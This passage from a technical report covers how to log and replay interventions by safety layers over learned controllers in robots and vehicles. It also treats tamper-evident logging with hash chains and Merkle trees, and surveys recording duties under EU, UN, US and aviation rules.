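An intervention record should start before the intervention, because the cause often comes earlier. On Qantas flight 72, the computers held an old reading for 1.2 s before accepting a false one, so a record that began with the dive would have missed the first false value. The usual solution is a rolling buffer of the most recent data. Ma and colleagues' software keeps one during training runs and saves it to disk when a run halts. On a machine, the buffer should cover at least the longest delay in the sensors and computers, plus any past data that the learned controller uses.

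Recording should continue until the margin returns to a chosen level. It also needs a time limit, because the margin may never reach that level, as with the filter in the braking example.

A log of interventions alone omits near misses. Suppose the guard's vehicle is coasting at 6 m/s and the learned controller brakes fully at 0.70 s, just before the guard would have done so. The vehicle stops 0.2 m from the obstacle without any intervention. To catch such cases, the logger can also start an event when the time until the layer must act falls below a limit, such as 0.1 s. If near misses become more frequent after an update, engineers can investigate before an incident occurs. Brat and Pai give such early signs as one reason to record monitoring data.

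Engineers also need to know how long the machine ran without interventions, because twelve interventions in 100 hours is ten times the rate of twelve in 1,000 hours. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 per 1,000 hours. An empty log might also mean that the logger was broken. A short summary every minute shows whether the logger was working, and can include the lowest margin and the number of obstacles approached. The obstacle count helps because an hour on an empty road tests the layer much less than an hour in a city.

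For many machines, the simplest solution is to store every step. A record of 25 numbers with 8 bytes each takes 200 bytes. At 100 records a second, this is

200 × 100 × 3,600 = 72 million bytes, or 72 MB an hour

A full day of records takes about 1.7 GB, which fits easily on a memory card. Five 32-byte hashes would add 160 bytes to every record, so the logger should write them once at the start and again only when a file changes.

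Raw sensor data take up much more space than the records. A camera producing ten 1 MB images per second generates 36 GB an hour, 500 times as much. To save space, engineers can keep only the images from around episodes and near misses. Keeping 30 s before and after a short event takes about 600 MB.

The recorder eventually has to overwrite old data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours and a car's event recorder as little as 30 s. At 72 MB an hour, 25 hours would take 1.8 GB. The recorder must not overwrite an episode until someone has copied it, and a legal retention period may require engineers to keep it longer.

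### Replay

To replay an intervention, an engineer runs the same software on the recorded inputs and compares its output with the recorded output. If the two outputs match exactly, the layer followed its program. If they differ, an input may be missing, a version may be wrong, the computer may have malfunctioned or someone may have altered the log.

An exact replay needs:

- the inputs at full precision
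- anything the layer remembered from earlier steps, such as a governor's last target, a guard's hold timer or a predictive filter's stored plan
- the same software and parameters, and preferably the same type of processor, because rounding can differ
- whether each calculation finished in time, because this can depend on how busy the computer was

Precision matters most near a threshold. In the sample record, the distance is 6.56 m. If the logger had rounded it to 6.6 m, h would be exactly 3 m in the replay and the filter would not intervene.

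The layer's memory can include the last input it issued, because actuators often have a maximum rate of change, which makes the range of permitted inputs depend on the previous one. Autenrieb and colleagues include such rate limits in their filter. Software tools can also change over the years, so Torens and colleagues say that engineers must archive the RTLola compiler itself, with its source code and documentation.

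Replay cannot show whether the inputs were accurate. If the distance sensor reads 1 m too long, then at 0.24 s the filter receives a distance of 7.56 m, calculates h = 3.96 m and does not intervene. The replay gives the same result, so the filter appears to have worked correctly. Comparing successive readings doesn't help, because the measured distance still falls by 6 cm every 10 ms, as it should at 6 m/s. Only independent evidence, such as a second sensor or the vehicle's final position, can reveal the error.

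Weak brakes are easier to find, as long as the record includes the machine's response as well as the layer's commands.

Replaying the layer also does not show what would have happened without it. To calculate how much margin the layer restored, engineers have to simulate the machine from the moment before the intervention, with the learned controller in charge, so the result depends on the simulation model. The simulation is easy for a vehicle coasting towards a fixed obstacle but much harder in traffic, where other drivers would have reacted differently.

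### Protecting the log from tampering

An operator or manufacturer may have a reason to change the log after an accident, and an attacker may want to hide an intrusion. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, cites Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system unable to prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

A common method is a hash chain. The logger calculates a digest for each record from the record itself and the previous digest:

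Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is a hash function. If someone changes record 500, its digest and all later ones no longer match. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies this method to robots, warns that a chain alone is not enough, because someone with full control of the log can delete it or replace it with a new, internally consistent chain. The robot therefore signs the latest digest at intervals or sends it to a separate trusted service, which is called anchoring.

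The interval between anchors determines how much recent data someone could change without detection. *CUSTOS* (2026) tests a log that anchors every 1,000 records. At 100 records a second, this leaves up to 10 s of data exposed, long enough to contain the whole braking example. The design detects only changes made after a record is anchored, and only if the signing key remains secret. A safety layer could add an anchor as soon as an episode begins and another when it ends.

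*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) uses a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains, and it needs to anchor only that root. To prove that one record belongs to a log of a million, the owner supplies the record and about 20 hashes. A manufacturer can therefore give an investigator the records of one episode without revealing the rest of the vehicle's location history.

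These methods protect a record only after the logger has written it, and they do not check whether its sensor readings are correct. They also do not keep the data private, so *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields and restricting who can read them.

### Keeping the logger from delaying the controller

A layer that runs 100 times a second has 10 ms per step, and a disk write can occasionally take longer. If the control program waits for the disk, the logger can cause the missed deadlines it is supposed to record. Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor not interfere with the correct behaviour of the system it observes, and the same should apply to the logger.

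The control program can instead copy each record into memory reserved in advance. A separate, lower-priority program then does the slow work of hashing, signing and storing the records. One megabyte holds 5,000 records, or 50 s of data. If the memory fills up, the control program discards new records and keeps running, and the gap in the record numbers shows how many are missing. For stronger separation, the logger can run on its own computer with a connection that only receives data.

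A crash can cut the power and erase whatever is still in ordinary memory, including data from the last moments before impact. The logger therefore needs either memory that keeps its contents without power or very frequent writes to permanent storage. If it writes every 0.1 s and each write finishes before the next begins, a power cut destroys at most 0.2 s of data, or about 20 records.

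## Recording duties in law and standards

To understand an intervention, an investigator needs to know what the learned controller proposed, what the safety layer issued and why the two differed. As of December 2026, none of the laws and standards below clearly requires a machine to store all three. Most let the manufacturer choose what data to record or require recording only after a crash, and some of the most relevant do not apply yet.

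### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers factory robots, construction machines and many other powered machines. It excludes military machines and most cars, tractors, aircraft, ships and trains. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved the regulation's start date from 14 to 20 January 2027. Until then, a directive from 2006 applies.

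One of the two recording duties in Annex III of the Regulation covers control systems in general. The machine must log "data generated in relation to an intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must be available for five years after the upload.

The Regulation does not define "intervention". Elsewhere in Annex III, the word refers to someone changing the machine's hardware or software, or to an operator stepping in, so it probably does not mean a safety layer overriding a controller. The five-year time limit supports this reading, because it runs from the upload. Taken literally, the limit also has odd results. If the last upload is in March 2027, the duty ends in March 2032, even if the machine runs for another ten years. If nobody updates the machine, the five years never start.

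The other duty is much closer to an intervention record. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the machine must keep these data for one year. A barrier-function filter on a factory robot could well be such a safety system. The record would have to include some reason for the filter's action, but the Regulation does not list the fields to record. A manufacturer might store only "speed limit active, brakes applied" and leave out what the learned controller had proposed.

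The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which learned controllers count. A network that keeps learning on the machine surely does, but one that the manufacturer freezes before sale may not, and then the one-year duty would not apply.

Both duties exist only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III. They give injured workers, insurers and outside researchers no right to see the data.

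### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main logging rule (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the sale. The Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, and those fields, such as the database searched, are useless for a controller. According to aai-institute's *Record keeping*, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

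Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, usually the manufacturers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

These duties have not started. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

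Under the same amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's logging rule and the provider's duty to keep logs, but the amendment does not require them to reflect the article on deployers. A factory that stores its robots' logs on its own servers might therefore have no equivalent duty to keep them. For aviation, the EU's rule-makers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components.

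A safety layer also makes it harder to tell what the Act covers. A deterministic layer follows rules written by engineers, so it may not legally be an AI system. The learned controller is one, but in a product it generally has to be a safety component to count as high-risk. The amended definition of a safety component covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks, and components whose failure endangers people or property. A manufacturer could argue that its learned controller is there for performance and that the layer prevents the controller's failure from endangering anyone. This argument gets stronger as the layer gets better. Regulators could reply that the layer's guarantee depends on assumptions that sometimes don't hold, so a bad controller still adds to the danger.

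### Automated driving

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which logs events such as activation, a request for the driver to take over, the start of an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. For each event, the car stores the date, the time to the nearest second and, where appropriate, a reason. A car moving at 6 m/s travels 6 m in a second, so this log would show that the car in the braking example made an emergency manoeuvre, but not how the manoeuvre unfolded. The log does not have to contain the proposed or the issued command.

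National law governs access to the data. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it.

Regulation 2022/1426 sets out the European Union's separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, its data-storage requirements also centre on a list of events with their reasons and times.

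A broader UN rule followed on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies it as UN Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Such UN rules normally take effect about six months after adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces an official's explanation that the rule relies more on safety management, a safety case and reports from service than on pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight.

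According to a guidance document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle logs time-stamped events, including activation, fallback responses and any exit from the conditions the system was designed for. It also stores a time series of its motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group agreed during drafting to make camera images compulsory from 7 s before the trigger to 7 s after it.

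This time series would give investigators far more information than the event log of Regulation 157, and 14 s is several times as long as the braking example. But if a safety layer prevents the collision, it may also prevent the trigger. The UN group on data recorders was still discussing near misses in March 2026, when it decided that the concept and its contribution to safety needed clarification. The summary of the guidance also doesn't mention the commands a learned controller proposes or those a safety layer issues.

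Ordinary crash recorders already store overrides. The European Union's crash-recorder rules include a data element for "ABS activity", which means that the anti-lock system is actively controlling the brakes. Together with the driver's use of the brake pedal, this gives a minimal record of an intervention: the driver asked for braking, and the anti-lock system changed how the brakes responded. The recorder must also store any sensor or system failure.

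A proposed amendment described by GlobalAutoRegs would also require vehicles to start a recording whenever the automatic emergency braking system commands braking, even without a crash. Countries would have to keep accepting some approvals under the older version until September 2033, so the change would be slow.

### Crash data in the United States

US federal rules do not require most cars to have a crash recorder, but they specify what a recorder must store if the manufacturer fits one. An airbag deployment or a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 s triggers the recording. The basic data include the car's speed and the use of the accelerator and brake during the last 5 s before the crash. A rule issued in December 2024 lengthens this period to 20 s for later models and raises the sampling rate from two to ten samples per second.

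Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve them, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. The required data would show how the car moved and what a human driver did with the pedals, but not what actions a learned controller proposed if one was driving.

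Separately, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since 2021 ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or advanced driver assistance was in use within 30 s of the crash. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. NHTSA publishes much of the data, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version and the written account of the crash, which are the parts most likely to help an outsider understand an intervention. The order does not require companies to log controller outputs, so a company can report only what its vehicle happened to record.

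### Aviation

ASTM F3269 is the industry standard for run time assurance on aircraft. Brat and Pai compared their own recommendations with its 2021 edition and identified matching requirements for several, such as checking the monitor's inputs. They identified none for their recommendation to record monitoring data, but their comparison was light, so the standard may still cover recording. Their recommendation does not specify which fields to record, how long to keep the data or who may access it.

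The EU Aviation Safety Agency, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, asks applicants to record the operational data needed to explain a system's behaviour afterwards. Explaining the behaviour of a learned controller behind a safety layer would be hard without records of the proposed command, the issued command and the active constraint. But the paper is guidance, and applicants and the agency have to settle the details for each project. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and planned work but no recording requirements.

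Large airliners must carry flight data recorders that keep the last 25 hours of data, including the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces and the status of the autopilot. Investigators can therefore compare what the pilots commanded with what the aircraft did. The US list of required data was written for pilots and conventional autopilots, and has no entry for a command that a learned controller proposed and a safety layer rejected.

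### Functional safety standards

Hess and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework for engineering safe road vehicles that contain AI, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 as guidance on functional safety for AI systems in general. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. Its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements.

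Functional safety standards mainly call for documented evidence from development. Like the development traces in the previous section, this evidence cannot explain a particular intervention. Engineers can derive a need for runtime logs from these standards, especially for monitoring a system after release, but they have to design the record themselves. A standard has legal force only if a law, a contract or a regulator relies on it.

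### Which duties would explain an intervention

The table applies the same test to each duty, assuming that a manufacturer stores only what the text clearly requires.

| Duty | Proposed command | Issued command | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, five-year log | no | no | no |
| Machinery Regulation, one-year record | not specified | not specified | yes, in general terms |
| AI Act logs | not specified | not specified | not specified |
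| UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 | no | no, only the type of event | a broad category |
| UN Regulation 185 | not in the summarised guidance | vehicle motion around a trigger | partly, through events and sensor data |
| US crash recorders | driver's inputs only | no, only the vehicle's response | no |
| US crash reports | no | no | only if the written account explains it |
| European aviation guidance | if needed to explain behaviour | if needed to explain behaviour | yes, in general terms |
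| functional safety standards | left to engineers | left to engineers | left to engineers |

A regulator could still ask for data marked "not specified" in the table, but a request made after an accident may come too late if the machine did not record the data at the time.

### The case for fuller records

Recording only crashes gives a biased picture of a safety layer. If a layer faces 100 dangerous situations and prevents a collision in 99 of them, a recorder triggered by collisions keeps data only on the one failure. Nobody could tell from that data whether the layer usually acted with plenty of margin in the other 99 or almost failed every time.

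The same recorder would not show that a learned controller is getting worse as long as the safety layer still catches its errors. Crash data would show no problem with the controllers described earlier that came to depend on their safety layer.

Fuller records can also protect manufacturers. If a robot injures someone, a record of both the controller's command and the safety layer's command can show that the layer correctly commanded braking but the brakes failed to respond. An investigator who had only a record of the robot's motion might blame the controller.

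### Objections

Vehicle manufacturers opposed a higher sampling rate for crash recorders because it would be burdensome to implement. The UN group still chose 10 samples per second over 2 because regulators wanted better data for reconstructing accidents. At 6 m/s, a vehicle then travels 0.6 m between samples instead of 3 m. A filter that runs 100 times a second still makes ten decisions per sample, so a chattering guard could look almost normal in such data.

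Storing the full record described in the previous section costs little, but testing, approval and memory that survives a crash cost more. Too many triggers can fill the memory with useless data. Trade bodies for vehicle manufacturers and suppliers object in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that a trigger based on sudden deceleration is too sensitive for storing time series over several months. A trigger based on the difference between the proposed and issued commands would avoid part of this problem, because hard braking chosen by the controller itself would not activate it.

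GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) describes a proposal that excludes the vehicle's identity and location, the date and time, and user information from the scope of the UN crash-recorder rule. This protects drivers' privacy but makes it harder to match the crash data with other logs. A shared counter that resets to zero whenever the vehicle starts would put the events in order without revealing the date. Camera images are more sensitive because they can show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. Commands, margins and constraint names reveal much less, so legislators could require recording those for every intervention and restrict images to serious events.

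A log that pairs each state with the learned controller's proposal could reveal trade secrets by helping a competitor copy the controller. At 100 records a second, an hour of driving provides 360,000 examples. Recording only interventions would greatly reduce this number, but the remaining records would concentrate on the controller's weak points. The Machinery Regulation protects manufacturers by allowing only authorities to see the logs, which excludes injured people and independent researchers. As a compromise, an independent laboratory could replay an episode in confidence and publish only its findings.

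Manufacturers may fear that a court will treat every recorded intervention as a near-accident, although many are tiny corrections. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that data from the storage system could be used in liability cases, but that this was not the main aim of the requirements. That aim does not bind courts. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

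Fear of liability could discourage voluntary logging, because a manufacturer that records little has little to disclose. The directive partly counters this by letting courts presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A common legal minimum for recording would address the problem more directly, because no manufacturer could gain an advantage by recording less than its competitors.

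The Commission could set such a minimum for machinery in the requirements due by August 2028. For vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group responsible for automated driving has asked for a mandate to keep Regulation 185 under review and draft amendments. In either case, it would close most of the gap to require systems to store the proposed and issued commands, the active constraint and the software versions whenever the two commands differ by more than a stated threshold.
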